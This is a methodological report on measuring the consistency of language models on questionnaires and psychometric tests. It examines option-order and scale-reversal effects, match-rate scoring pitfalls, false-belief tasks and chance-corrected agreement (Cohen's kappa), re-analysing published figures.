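| Random sample of orders | As many as the budget allows | An option may land in one place too often |

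How the options are reordered affects what a low match rate means. Under rotation, a model that always chooses the first of five options has a match rate of 0 between any two orders, and one that guesses at random has an expected rate of 0.2. With two independent random shuffles, both models have an expected rate of 0.2, because the same option comes first in both orders one time in five (calculated here). With shuffles, the match rate therefore can't distinguish position bias from guessing, so the tester has to look at which positions the model chose.

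For their emotion tests, Li and colleagues put the correct option at A, B, C and D in turn and placed the other options at random. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four runs was below 0.1 for most models, but on the test of how to act in emotional situations it was 0.118 for Llama3-8b and 0.121 for Llama3-70b. With 200 items per run, independent random answers would give a standard deviation of at most about 0.035 (calculated here), so chance alone is unlikely to explain those two figures.

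*There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), a study of how test settings alter model rankings, presented four options in their original order and in five fixed shuffles. Every model therefore got the same six forms, so differences between models can't come from differences in the shuffles they received. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reshuffled the options of its scenario items at each administration and recorded the order. With thirty runs per item, each of four options would come first seven or eight times on average, which is enough to balance the positions. But each of the 24 possible orders would come up only about once, which is too few to measure the effect of any particular order on one item.

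*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives little support for the idea that a tester can avoid these problems by finding one good order and using it throughout. All three models in the study showed large order effects on closed-ended opinion questions, and no single order consistently gave the best results. Orders that began with the option "Refused" generally made the models' answers less like people's.

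### Rating scales

The options on a rating scale are ordered from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Shuffling them at random produces a list that few people would recognise as a scale, so most testers reverse the scale instead. They can do this in two ways. They can list the options from 5 down to 1 while 5 still means "strongly agree", which changes only the position of each answer. Or they can keep the numbers in place and reverse their meanings, so that 1 means "strongly agree". *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which compared people's and models' ratings of short fictional cases, used the second method.

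Flipping the meanings of the numbers tests whether a model follows the new scale, as well as testing for position bias. A model that associates higher numbers with more of something may still answer 5 for "strongly agree" after 5 has been changed to mean "strongly disagree". The tester converts the flipped ratings by subtracting them from 6, so this 5 becomes 1 and counts as a complete reversal of opinion, even though the model's opinion has not changed.

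Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LMLPA*, gave GPT-4-Turbo the Big Five Inventory with the scale in both directions, so that "very much like me" was 5 on one form and 1 on the other. Sixteen of the 44 answers changed, a match rate of 0.64 (calculated here), and weighted kappa was 0.401. The temperature was 0, so random sampling can explain little of the disagreement. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) also found large shifts in answers to survey questions about cultural values when the scale changed between ascending and descending. Answers also shifted when the model had to give only an option's identifier.

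The midpoint of a five-point scale stays the same under either kind of reversal, so a model that keeps answering 3 to every item, as ChatGPT did for extraversion, has a match rate of 1.

Average scores can also hide severe position bias. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) gave personality items to OPT, an early family of open models, with the five options in several orders. On one trait, one of the models averaged 2.62 when "very accurate" came first and 2.81 when "moderately accurate" came first. The standard deviation fell from 1.97 to 0.98, probably because the model chose the first option every time, but the averages alone could suggest a moderate and fairly stable personality.

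The arithmetic supports this explanation. Some items describe the opposite of the trait, so testers score them in reverse. "Very accurate" therefore scores 5 on regular items and 1 on reversed ones, while "moderately accurate" scores 4 or 2. If a share *p* of the items describe the trait itself, always choosing the first option gives an average of 1 + 4*p* in one order and 2 + 2*p* in the other. An average of 2.62 in the first order implies that *p* is 0.405, which predicts 2.81 for the second, matching the published figure. The same calculation works for the model's other four traits, each with its own value of *p* (calculated here). OPT is much less capable than current models, but anyone who reports only trait averages can still miss a pattern like this.

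*AuAu* reports only small effects of option order in its rating-scale experiments. In *Stance Drift*, reversing the order changed the main summary measure only from 0.570 to 0.584. But *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which examines how far models give way to opinions that users express, points out that a summary measure can stay the same while results for individual items change, and it measures order effects item by item. For OLMo-3 7B Instruct in one prompt format, the pattern of giving way across items was nearly the same under two wordings of the user's opinion, with an agreement of 0.92. Between two orders of the answers, the agreement was −0.01, so a tester who had checked only the wording would have judged the pattern highly reliable.

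### Opinion questions with reworded and reordered scales

Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, explicitly present these checks as a test of parallel-forms reliability. They started with 1,235 subjective questions from OpinionQA, a collection of public-opinion survey questions. For one set of forms they gave each question five reworded answer scales, and for another they put its options in six orders. The reworded scales also varied in the number of options and in polarity, meaning which end is positive. The researchers also used four formats for the option labels. If they combined every order with every format, each question had 24 versions in the reordered set alone, or 29,640 prompts per model (calculated here).

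The researchers tested eight open-weight models from four families, each as a base model, trained only to continue text, and as an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow requests. They measured consistency with four metrics because a model can be stable in one respect and unstable in another.

The base models failed, as they favoured the first options, gave answers that depended on the labels, and often didn't answer in the required format. Some of their answers to the same question switched to the opposite side of the scale. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* also found that base models gave many more invalid responses than instruction-tuned ones and often listed several options instead of choosing one. A tester who wants to know what opinions a model picked up before instruction tuning therefore can't just give the base model a questionnaire.

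Instruction tuning reduced the variance of the responses by about 50%, and the tuned models could treat differently worded scales with the same meaning as equivalent. Kandlinger and colleagues conclude that reliability is an engineered property that depends on both training and prompt design. Their comparison supports this, since the two versions of a model share the same earlier training. But a 50% reduction in variance lowers the standard deviation by only about 29% (calculated here). Variance could also fall because the model learned to choose the neutral option more often, so greater consistency is weak evidence that tuning gave the model firmer opinions.

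Their third finding is that the instruction-tuned models were more consistent without labels when the options appeared in random order. Kandlinger and colleagues attribute this to conflicts in symbol binding, since without labels the model doesn't have to connect an answer with a letter or number that has moved. On these questions, this problem apparently outweighed the benefit of having an easy way to refer to each option.

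### Remedies and what they cost

The standard remedy is to average over several orders. If the orders are balanced, a preference for the first place helps every option equally and cancels out. Using more orders requires more computing, and averaging also changes what a score means. A model that always chooses the first of two options gets an average halfway between them on every item. The tester may read this as indifference, although the model gave a definite answer each time.

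In *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), a study of models' judgements in several languages, averaging over orders added intermediate scores, a mild version of this effect. Testers can avoid the confusion by publishing the results for each order alongside the average. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a more discouraging result by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that adjusting for order and label biases worked but moved the models' survey answers towards uniformly random ones, leaving little to measure.

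*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* proposes a less compute-intensive correction called PriDe. It estimates how much probability a model gives each label regardless of content, then removes that preference from the answers. In an invented example, a model gives "A" a probability of 0.75 in general and 0.60 on a particular item, and gives "B" the rest. Dividing each label's probability on the item by its general probability gives 0.8 for "A" (0.60/0.75) and 1.6 for "B" (0.40/0.25), so the corrected answer is "B". The method needs no answer key and little extra computing, but the tester needs access to the model's probabilities. Because it corrects for labels, a preference for a position in the list may remain.

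*Look at the Text* (2024) compares the probability of the first token, usually the option letter, with the answer that the model writes out. It questions whether testers should rely on first-token probabilities at all, and argues that instruction-tuned models are more robust to changes in order than those probabilities suggest. Reading the written answer takes more work, because the model has to generate it and a program has to interpret it, but it is probably the better measure of what a user would see.

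Removing the labels takes away one source of bias, but the order of the options remains another. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) had models answer with an exact phrase such as "Somewhat like me" and presented the phrases in two opposite orders. Scoring these answers needs care because a case-insensitive search for "Like me" can also match "Not like me at all".

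Option order has no effect only if the model never sees the options as a list. *There Is No Neutral Harness* includes such a format, in which a program measures the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length and picks the option with the highest score. But the model then scores each option without seeing the others, which is a different task from choosing among them. An option with common phrasing may also score highest because its words are more predictable.

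Open-ended questions also remove the list of options. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* found that 81% of judgements given in free sentences were at one end of the scale, compared with 57% of labelled answers in a single order. The labelled format may conceal definite judgements, or raters may find it hard to recognise a half-hearted judgement in a sentence. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) found that long-form answers tended to be more consistent than multiple-choice ones, but the researchers had to group the long answers by meaning manually, so the result depends partly on their judgement of what counts as the same answer.

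Zheng and colleagues replaced this manual work with an AI rater. They rewrote the Big Five Inventory as open questions about how a model uses language and had GPT-4-Turbo rate the answers from 1 to 5. When they reversed the rater's scale, 6 of 44 scores changed and kappa was 0.877, compared with 16 changes and 0.401 for the ordinary questionnaire. They present this as evidence that the new system is more robust, but the reversal tested the answering model in the ordinary questionnaire and the rater in the new one. The rater was scoring answers already written, so the higher kappa can't show that the respondent would write equivalent answers a second time.

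The rater still answers a multiple-choice question, and some raters do it badly, so a tester who switches to open answers still has to run the reversal on the rater. With Llama3-8B as the rater, kappa after the reversal was only 0.279, and Zheng and colleagues dropped that model from the later tests. GPT-4-Turbo's ratings correlated with those of three human raters at 0.83 to 0.88, which is good evidence that it can do the job.

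Open questions may also measure something different from what the rating scale measured. Mixtral-8\*7b scored 2.14 on extraversion in Li and colleagues' rating-scale test, but 5 when it described its reactions to a short scenario and two other models rated the description. A tester who switches to open questions to avoid position bias therefore can't assume that the new scores are comparable to the old ones.

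## How the match rate is computed, and what right-or-wrong scoring does to it

Whether the second form rewords the items or reorders the options, the tester has two sets of answers to reduce to one number. The tester first pairs each item on the first form with its counterpart on the second. If the second form reorders the options, the tester also needs a record of the new order to translate a reply of "B" back into the option it stood for.

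The model should then take each form in a fresh conversation. If its answers to the first form are still visible, it may copy them on the second, which would raise the match rate without showing that the answers are stable. *From Prompts to Constructs* lists this build-up of earlier text, called context accumulation, among the complications that have no direct parallel in human testing. Starting a new conversation for every item is safest. Lin recommends running such tests through an API, a programming interface to the model, instead of a chat website, because an API lets the tester choose the exact model version and set the temperature. Lin also advises testers to allow for caching, in which a provider stores material from earlier requests. If the provider returned a stored reply instead of a new one, two runs would agree whether or not the model's answers were stable.

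Next, the tester has to find the answer in each reply. Li and colleagues did this with automatic scripts for every test with fixed options. Their instructions for two-option items tell the model to reply only with "A" or "B" and not to begin with "As an AI language model" or "I cannot". A script searching for a capital A would find one in "As an AI language model", so the rule prevents some scoring errors. It also pushes a model to choose when it would otherwise have declined, and the match rate then describes choices made under that pressure.

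### The formula and a ten-item example

Li and colleagues score each answer as correct or incorrect before they compare the forms:

MR = (1/n) Σ 1(x_i = x'_i)

Here n is the number of pairs. The value x_i is 1 if the model answers item i correctly on the first form and 0 otherwise, and x'_i is the equivalent value for the second form. The expression 1(x_i = x'_i) is 1 when the two values are equal and 0 when they differ.

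Each item in the invented example below has three options. The letters a, b and c identify the options by content, regardless of their order in the list.

| Item | Keyed answer | Form 1 | Form 2 | x | x' | Same result? | Same choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | a | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | c | c | c | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | b | b | b | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | a | a | c | 1 | 0 | No | No |
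| 5 | b | c | c | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | c | a | b | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 7 | a | a | a | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | b | a | b | 0 | 1 | No | No |
| 9 | c | b | a | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 10 | b | b | b | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Eight of the ten results agree, so the match rate (MR) is 0.80. Items 4 and 8 changed in opposite directions, so the model got six items right on each form, and a tester who compared only the totals would have seen no change. The accuracies on the two forms can differ by at most 1 − MR, but the difference can be much smaller.

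The match rate also depends on how the tester counts refusals and unreadable replies. Suppose the model had refused item 5 on the second form. If the tester counts a refusal as wrong, the pair still matches and the match rate stays at 0.80. If the tester drops the pair, seven of the nine remaining pairs match, and the rate is 0.78. If the tester treats a refusal as a third kind of result, the rate falls to 0.70. For a model that refused every item on both forms, the match rate would be 1.00 if refusals count as wrong, but undefined if the tester drops them, because no pairs would remain. Under any of these rules, a report of the match rate should also give the number of refusals on each form.

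With three or more forms, the tester must also decide whether to count an item as a match only when all forms agree, or to average the match rates of every pair of forms. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024), which presents a personality test for language models called TRAIT, used three prompt templates and counted an item as consistent only if the model gave the same response under all three. It reported sensitivity, which is 1 minus the share of consistent items. Suppose a model gives the same response all three times on eight of ten items and splits two to one on the other two. Sensitivity is 0.20, which corresponds to agreement of 0.80. Averaging the match rates of the three pairs of templates gives 0.87, because a two-to-one split still contains one matching pair. Requiring all forms to agree also becomes stricter with each form the tester adds.

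### Two different wrong answers count as a match

On items 6 and 9 the model changed its answer, but the formula counted a match because both answers were wrong. The same could happen if the match rate were applied to the emotion tests that Li and colleagues used. In one item, Sarah learns that her younger brother is being bullied, and he begs her not to tell their parents. The four options include promising to keep the secret and confronting the bullies herself. Assuming the keyed answer is to suggest that he talk to a teacher or counsellor, a model could choose secrecy on one form and confrontation on the other, and the pair would count as a match. Li and colleagues used the standard deviation of accuracy instead, so their published results don't contain this error.

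The choice-level match rate in the ten-item example is only 0.60, because the model chose the same content on six of the ten items. When the two forms have the same keyed answers, the choice-level rate can't be higher than the right-or-wrong rate, since the same choice is always scored the same way. The gap between the two rates is the share of items on which the model chose two different wrong answers.

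Right-or-wrong scoring also makes the match rate depend on the answer key. The model changed its answer on items 4, 6, 8 and 9. If the keyed answer to each of those items were the option the model never chose, it would be wrong on both forms, so all four pairs would count as matches and the match rate would be 1.00. If the keyed answer were one of the two options it did choose, all four pairs would be mismatches and the rate would be 0.60. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so an error in the key or a dispute over it can look like a change in the model's stability.

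This doesn't happen when each item has only two options. For example, the moral dilemmas that Li and colleagues took from the MoralChoice survey include 680 that are meant to be ambiguous. In one, a driver has hit a deer and can either leave it injured on the road or kill it to end its pain. Both actions are described as unfavourable, but Li and colleagues treat one action in each dilemma as closer to common sense and score the model against it. Llama3-8b chose that action 30.7% of the time. Someone who thought the key was wrong throughout would reverse it, and the model would then score 69.3%. Its match rate between two ways of asking would still be 0.790, because reversing the key swaps right and wrong answers on both forms.

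Even when scoring compares choices, the match rate can depend on the order in which the actions appear. One question type lists the actions as (A) and (B) and asks which the model would do. The other asks whether it prefers the first action to the second, and the model answers yes or no. In Li and colleagues' printed templates, action 1 is both option A and the action that "yes" favors. A model that always answered "A" to one question type and "yes" to the other would therefore choose action 1 every time and have a match rate of 1.00 under either kind of scoring (inferred here from the templates). Reversing the actions in one of the two templates would reduce its match rate to 0.

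Many psychological questionnaires have no correct answers. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), which presents a framework for giving psychometric tests to language models, used the Beck Depression Inventory, which has 21 questions with four options each, numbered from 0 to 3 for increasing risk of depression. A second form reversed the order of the options and renumbered them, so that higher numbers meant lower risk. On that form, the total scores of GPT-4o mini and a Llama model fell significantly, enough to put them in a different severity category, while those of a Qwen model rose slightly.

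A tester would have to invent an answer key to compute a right-or-wrong match rate for this inventory. If "no symptom" were the keyed answer, a model that moved from a mild symptom to the most severe one would be wrong both times, and the pair would count as a match. A choice-level rate needs no key and would count the pair as a mismatch. But it would treat a move from 0 to 1 the same as a move from 0 to 3, so for a graded scale the tester should also report the average size of the changes.

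### The false-belief task

The false-belief stories in Li and colleagues' benchmark seem unaffected by this problem because each question has two options and a correct answer that few people would dispute. There are two sets of 20 items. In the unexpected content task, a character sees a closed container with a misleading label. In the unexpected transfer task, someone moves an object while the character is away.

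In one transfer story, Cecilia puts a packet of saffron in a drawer. While she is on the phone, her daughter moves it to the cupboard. The first question asks where Cecilia will look for the saffron, and the correct answer is the drawer. The second asks what the packet falls out of, and the correct answer is the cupboard. The second question checks that the model has understood the story. A model passes an item only if it answers both questions correctly.

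Li and colleagues checked both tasks by swapping the answer options and, separately, by swapping labels and contents, as with the wine and beer bottles. The transfer stories have no labels, so the second check presumably swapped the two locations instead. The table gives the published pass rates and match rates.

| Model | Content: passed | Content: options swapped | Content: labels swapped | Transfer: passed | Transfer: options swapped | Transfer: labels swapped |
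|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17.5% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 17.5% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 85% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM4 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 50% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 35% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama3-8b | 45% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 15% | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Llama3-70b | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 85% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7b | 40% | 0.40 | 0.65 | 5% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
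| Mixtral-8\*7b | 57.5% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Mixtral-8\*22b | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Li and colleagues consider Llama3-8b's and Mistral-7b's results on the content task unreliable evidence about theory of mind, because swapping the answer options changed so many of them. On the transfer task, both models have perfect option-swap match rates. Across all nine models, swapping the options changed 45 of 180 results on the content task and one of 180 on the transfer task (calculated here).

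Mistral-7b passed 5% of the transfer items. Its match rate of 1.00 means it failed the same items in both orders. This might reflect a stable way of reading the stories, or answers that don't depend on them.

### A model that always chooses the first option

Suppose a model always chooses the first option. When the options for the saffron story are "(A) cupboard, (B) drawer", it answers "cupboard" to both questions and gets only the second right. When the options are reversed, it answers "drawer" to both and gets only the first right. It fails the item in either order, and it fails every other item in both tasks the same way, because the two questions about a story always have different correct answers. The model has an accuracy of 0% and a match rate of 1.00.

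The table compares this model with three others. Each cell in the middle columns gives the answers to the two questions in order. For the choice-level rate, an item counts as a match only if both answers stay the same.

| How the model answers | Cupboard listed first | Drawer listed first | Passes | Right-or-wrong match rate | Choice-level match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the story | Drawer, cupboard | Drawer, cupboard | In both orders | 1 | 1 |
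| Always names the real location | Cupboard, cupboard | Cupboard, cupboard | In neither | 1 | 1 |
| Always picks the first option | Cupboard, cupboard | Drawer, drawer | In neither | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the first option on question 1, answers question 2 correctly | Cupboard, cupboard | Drawer, cupboard | In one | 0 | 0 |

A more severe position bias can produce a better match rate. In the last two rows, a model that relies on position for one question gets 0, and a model that relies on it for both gets 1. This could explain some of the difference between the content and transfer tasks, although the published figures can't confirm it.

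The cause is the same as in the ten-item example. Two questions with two options each give four possible pairs of answers, only one of which passes. A two-question item therefore behaves like a single question with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the match rate counts any two of the wrong ones as a match.

Swapping the labels doesn't expose the habit either. If the options stay in place as "(A) beer, (B) wine", the model answers "beer" twice on each form and fails both. A model that always answers "wine" also fails both, so it too has a perfect match rate. Li and colleagues do write that consistently *accurate* results are what matters, and a reader who also checks the pass rate will not mistake such a model for a competent one. But that reader could still wrongly conclude from the match rate that the model's answers are stable.

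### Did the match rate use the two-question pass?

This demonstration assumes that Li and colleagues compared whether the model passed each item as a whole. Their formula refers to the correct answer to a question and doesn't specify what counts as correct when an item has two questions. If they had compared only the answers to the first question, the model that always picks the first option would have a match rate of 0, and Mistral-7b's 1.00 would be good evidence against position bias.

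The published figures can be used to test the assumption, though the inference is this report's own. All 36 match rates are multiples of 0.05, as they would be with 20 results per form. Comparing 40 questions separately would also have allowed values such as 0.975, so Li and colleagues probably compared one result per item. That result could still have come from the first question alone.

The pass rates help rule that out. ChatGPT's 17.5% can't come from a single run of 20 items, because it would mean 3.5 passes. It fits 7 passes out of 40, so the pass rates are probably averages over the two option orders. An item that the model passes in both orders adds two to the total number of passes, an item that it fails in both adds nothing, and an item whose result changes adds one. So if the match rate compares passes, the total number of passes must be odd exactly when the number of changed results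 is odd.

For ChatGPT on the content task, a match rate of 0.85 means 3 changed results, and both 7 and 3 are odd. The rule holds in all 18 cases (nine models on two tasks). Some are weak evidence, since a model that passes everything in both orders would satisfy the rule under almost any scoring. Seven cases have at least one changed result. If each had an even chance of fitting the rule by coincidence, all seven would fit about once in 128 times.

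The label-swap match rates serve as a comparison. The pass rates don't come from the label-swapped forms, so there is no reason to expect the rule to hold for these match rates, and it holds in only 9 of 18 cases. The evidence that the option-swap rates compare two-question passes is therefore strong, though indirect.

### What the choice-level rates could have been

Under that scoring, the published figures show how many items each model passed in both orders, in one order or in neither. They also put limits on the choice-level match rate. A model that passed an item in both orders must have given the same answers each time, and one that passed in only one order must have changed an answer. If it failed in both orders, its answers may or may not have matched. The figures below are this report's own calculations.

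| Model | Content: both / one / neither | Content: possible choice-level rate | Transfer: both / one / neither | Transfer: possible choice-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2 / 3 / 15 | 0.10–0.85 | 3 / 1 / 16 | 0.15–0.95 |
| GPT-4 | 19 / 1 / 0 | 0.95 | 17 / 0 / 3 | 0.85–1.00 |
| GLM4 | 20 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 10 / 0 / 10 | 0.50–1.00 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 7 / 6 / 7 | 0.35–0.70 | 7 / 0 / 13 | 0.35–1.00 |
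| Llama3-8b | 2 / 14 / 4 | 0.10–0.30 | 3 / 0 / 17 | 0.15–1.00 |
| Llama3-70b | 20 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 17 / 0 / 3 | 0.85–1.00 |
| Mistral-7b | 2 / 12 / 6 | 0.10–0.40 | 1 / 0 / 19 | 0.05–1.00 |
| Mixtral-8\*7b | 7 / 9 / 4 | 0.35–0.55 | 6 / 0 / 14 | 0.30–1.00 |
| Mixtral-8\*22b | 20 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 10 / 0 / 10 | 0.50–1.00 |

Li and colleagues describe GPT-4, GLM4, Llama3-70b and Mixtral-8\*22b as strongly robust to option position. That conclusion holds on the content task under either kind of scoring. On the transfer task, it is secure for GPT-4 and Llama3-70b, which can't have changed their answers on more than three items. GLM4 and Mixtral-8\*22b each got ten items wrong both times, and the match rate doesn't show whether they gave the same wrong answers.

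For Mistral-7b, the range is so wide that the match rate is almost useless as a measure of stability. The model's 12 changed results on the content task make it plausible that it chose answers by position on the transfer task. But a model can also fail such stories by always naming the real location. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), which examines how models separate what a character believes from what is true, describes a similar tendency in a model with 3 billion parameters. That model scored 0.28 on stories that mentioned two colours, well below the 0.50 expected from random choice, and 0.94 on stories that mentioned only one, where copying the colour was enough.

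*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) found that 14 of the 41 open-weight models it tested (34%) were sensitive to what a story implied about a character's knowledge. The other 27 might well have had high match rates, since a model that always gives an object's real location, regardless of what the character knows, answers consistently.

### Items and scores that expose the habit

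A model that repeats one word always fails Li and colleagues' task because every item involves a false belief. If Cecilia had watched her daughter move the saffron, both correct answers would be "cupboard". A model that always picked the first option would then pass in one order and fail in the other, so its match rate on such items would be 0. Adding true-belief stories would make this habit detectable even with right-or-wrong scoring.

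*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 192 stories with this design, 16 versions of each of 12 scenarios. The character sees the object move in half of them and is absent in the other half. The versions also vary which location comes first in the story and which comes last, and whether the question states outright what the character *thinks*. People answered 83% of the false-belief questions correctly, so even a competent respondent would get some items wrong.

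True-belief versions also catch a model that assumes characters are always mistaken. Li and colleagues give this shortcut as a reason for their second question, but in the saffron story that question is about the packet, not Cecilia, so a model could pass by assuming that Cecilia is wrong and reporting the packet's real location.

Kosinski (2024), in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, set a much stricter standard for passing a task. Li and colleagues adapted their stories from an earlier version of this work. Each of Kosinski's 40 tasks has one false-belief scenario, three closely matched true-belief scenarios and reversed versions of all four, and a model must solve all eight to get credit. The score therefore already requires, in effect, consistency across parallel versions, and a model with a fixed habit is very unlikely to pass.

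A right-or-wrong match rate is less informative when a model must solve all eight scenarios to pass a task. A model that solved seven scenarios on one form and none on the other would fail both, and the pair would count as a match. The older models in Kosinski's study solved no tasks. If a model solves no tasks on either form, the match rate is 1.00, whatever wrong answers it gave.

A tester who wants to keep a simple pass rule can publish other results alongside the match rate. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* varies the order of the clauses in each story independently of what the character can see, and reports accuracy separately for each order. It treats a large gap between orders as a sign that the model is repeating the last colour mentioned. With two-question items, the tester has to report this accuracy for each question separately, because pass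 rates can hide the gap. A model that always picks the first option fails every item in both orders, but its accuracy on the first question would go from 0% to 100% if the options in every item were swapped.

It also helps to report the share of items passed on both forms. GPT-4 and Mistral-7b have the same option-swap match rate on the transfer task, but GPT-4 passed 17 of the 20 items in both orders and Mistral-7b passed one. The tester still needs the choices themselves to tell a stable wrong answer from an unstable one.

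## Agreement expected by chance

Comparing the model's choices removes only one source of false agreement. A model that gets nearly everything right on both forms will still have a high match rate, whether or not it repeats its few errors. To interpret a match rate, the tester needs to know how high it would be if the two sets of results were unrelated.

### Two unrelated sets of results

Suppose a model gets a share *p* of the items right on the first form and a share *q* right on the second. If the results are independent, a right answer on the first form doesn't make a right answer on the second any more or less likely. The model then gets an item right on both forms with probability *pq* and wrong on both with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Either outcome counts as a match, so the expected match rate is their sum:

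chance agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If *p* and *q* are both 0.95, the expected match rate for independent results is 0.9025 + 0.0025, or 90.5%. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares image recognition in people and models, gives the same figure and argues that raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy. At 71.9% accuracy, the average in one of its tests, independent results still match about 60% of the time.

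Chance agreement is the part of the match rate that would be expected from the two pass rates alone, if results on one form were independent of results on the other. The word "chance" is slightly misleading, because a model that gets 95% of the items right is not guessing.

The same reasoning applies to a choice-level match rate. For each option, the tester multiplies the share of items for which the model chose it on one form by the corresponding share on the other form, then adds the products. If a model picks the midpoint of a five-point scale 90% of the time on both forms, and each of the other ratings 2.5% of the time, its chance agreement is about 0.81.

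### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen, an American psychologist, proposed a correction in 1960 for two judges who sort the same material into categories. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022), which concerns the consistency of forensic firearms examiners, quotes his view that counting agreements is "the most primitive approach". Cohen's kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

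κ = (MR − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when every result matches, 0 when the match rate equals chance agreement, and negative when the match rate is below chance agreement. Suppose two forms have a match rate of 0.95. If the model passed 95% of the items on each form, kappa is 0.045/0.095, or 0.47. If it passed 50% on each, kappa is 0.90.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied kappa to right-or-wrong results to test whether people and neural networks fail on the same images. The networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. But agreement between networks and people was close to chance in two of the experiments, so similar accuracy would not have shown that they recognised objects similarly. When two forms replace the two observers, kappa measures whether a model fails the same items on both forms.

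*More Accurate, Less Human* also shows that the numerator of kappa is twice the covariance between the two sets of results. If the two pass rates are equal, kappa is therefore the ordinary correlation across items between the two sets, scored as ones and zeros (derived here). Like any correlation, it needs variation, so it can't reliably show consistency if the model passes almost every item, just as a test of people can't show high reliability if the people hardly differ.

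### The MoralChoice dilemmas

Li and colleagues' moral dilemmas show how much the correction can matter. The dilemmas come from Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, who built two sets. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of hitting them. GPT-4 wrote the drafts, and three human annotators judged each scenario. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, both actions are unattractive, as when a terminally ill mother asks for help to die. The researchers wrote 100 of these by hand and used an earlier OpenAI model to generate more. (Both papers give a total of 1,767 scenarios, but the two sets add up to 1,367.)

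Li and colleagues asked the models about each scenario in two forms, as an A-or-B question and as a yes-or-no question. GPT-4's match rate between the two forms was 0.991 on the low-ambiguity scenarios and 0.829 on the high-ambiguity ones. Every other model's rate was also lower on the high-ambiguity scenarios, and they conclude that models are more susceptible to changes in the prompt when they are less certain of the answer.

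The scores and match rates below are published figures. Chance agreement and kappa are calculated here, assuming that each model had the same pass rate on both forms.

| Model | Low: score | Low: match rate | Low: chance | Low: kappa | High: score | High: match rate | High: chance | High: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.978 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.11 | 0.571 | 0.651 | 0.510 | 0.29 |
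| GPT-4 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.00 | 0.651 | 0.829 | 0.546 | 0.62 |
| GLM4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Undefined | 0.682 | 0.860 | 0.566 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 0.923 | 0.846 | 0.858 | −0.08 | 0.464 | 0.693 | 0.503 | 0.38 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.927 | 0.907 | 0.865 | 0.31 | 0.307 | 0.790 | 0.575 | 0.51 |
| Llama3-70b | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.00 | 0.589 | 0.846 | 0.516 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.978 | 0.26 | 0.680 | 0.543 | 0.565 | −0.05 |
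| Mixtral-8\*7b | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.00 | 0.743 | 0.816 | 0.618 | 0.52 |
| Mixtral-8\*22b | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Undefined | 0.623 | 0.775 | 0.530 | 0.52 |

GPT-4's match rate is lower on the high-ambiguity scenarios than on the low-ambiguity ones, but its kappa is higher, at 0.62 compared with about 0. On the low-ambiguity set, six of its 687 results changed between the two forms, and it failed no scenario on both. At that pass rate, unrelated results would look the same. On the high-ambiguity set, 116 of its 680 results changed, while unrelated results would have produced about 309 changes.

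Kappa is undefined for GLM4 and Mixtral-8\*22b on the low-ambiguity set because they made no errors, so the formula divides zero by zero. For six of the other seven models, kappa is higher on the ambiguous scenarios. The exception is Mistral-7b, whose match rate of 0.543 on those scenarios is slightly below the 0.565 expected by chance.

### How much the result depends on the assumptions

The calculation assumes that each published score is an average over both forms, which the paper doesn't state but the figures support. Mistral-7b's high-ambiguity score of 0.680 can't come from one form of 680 scenarios, because 462 right answers would round to 0.679 and 463 to 0.681. It fits 925 right answers out of 1,360 across both forms. Five of the 18 scores rule out a single form in this way.

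The odd-and-even rule from the false-belief task gives a second check. Eight scores are precise enough to test it, and all eight fit. That would happen by chance about once in 256 times.

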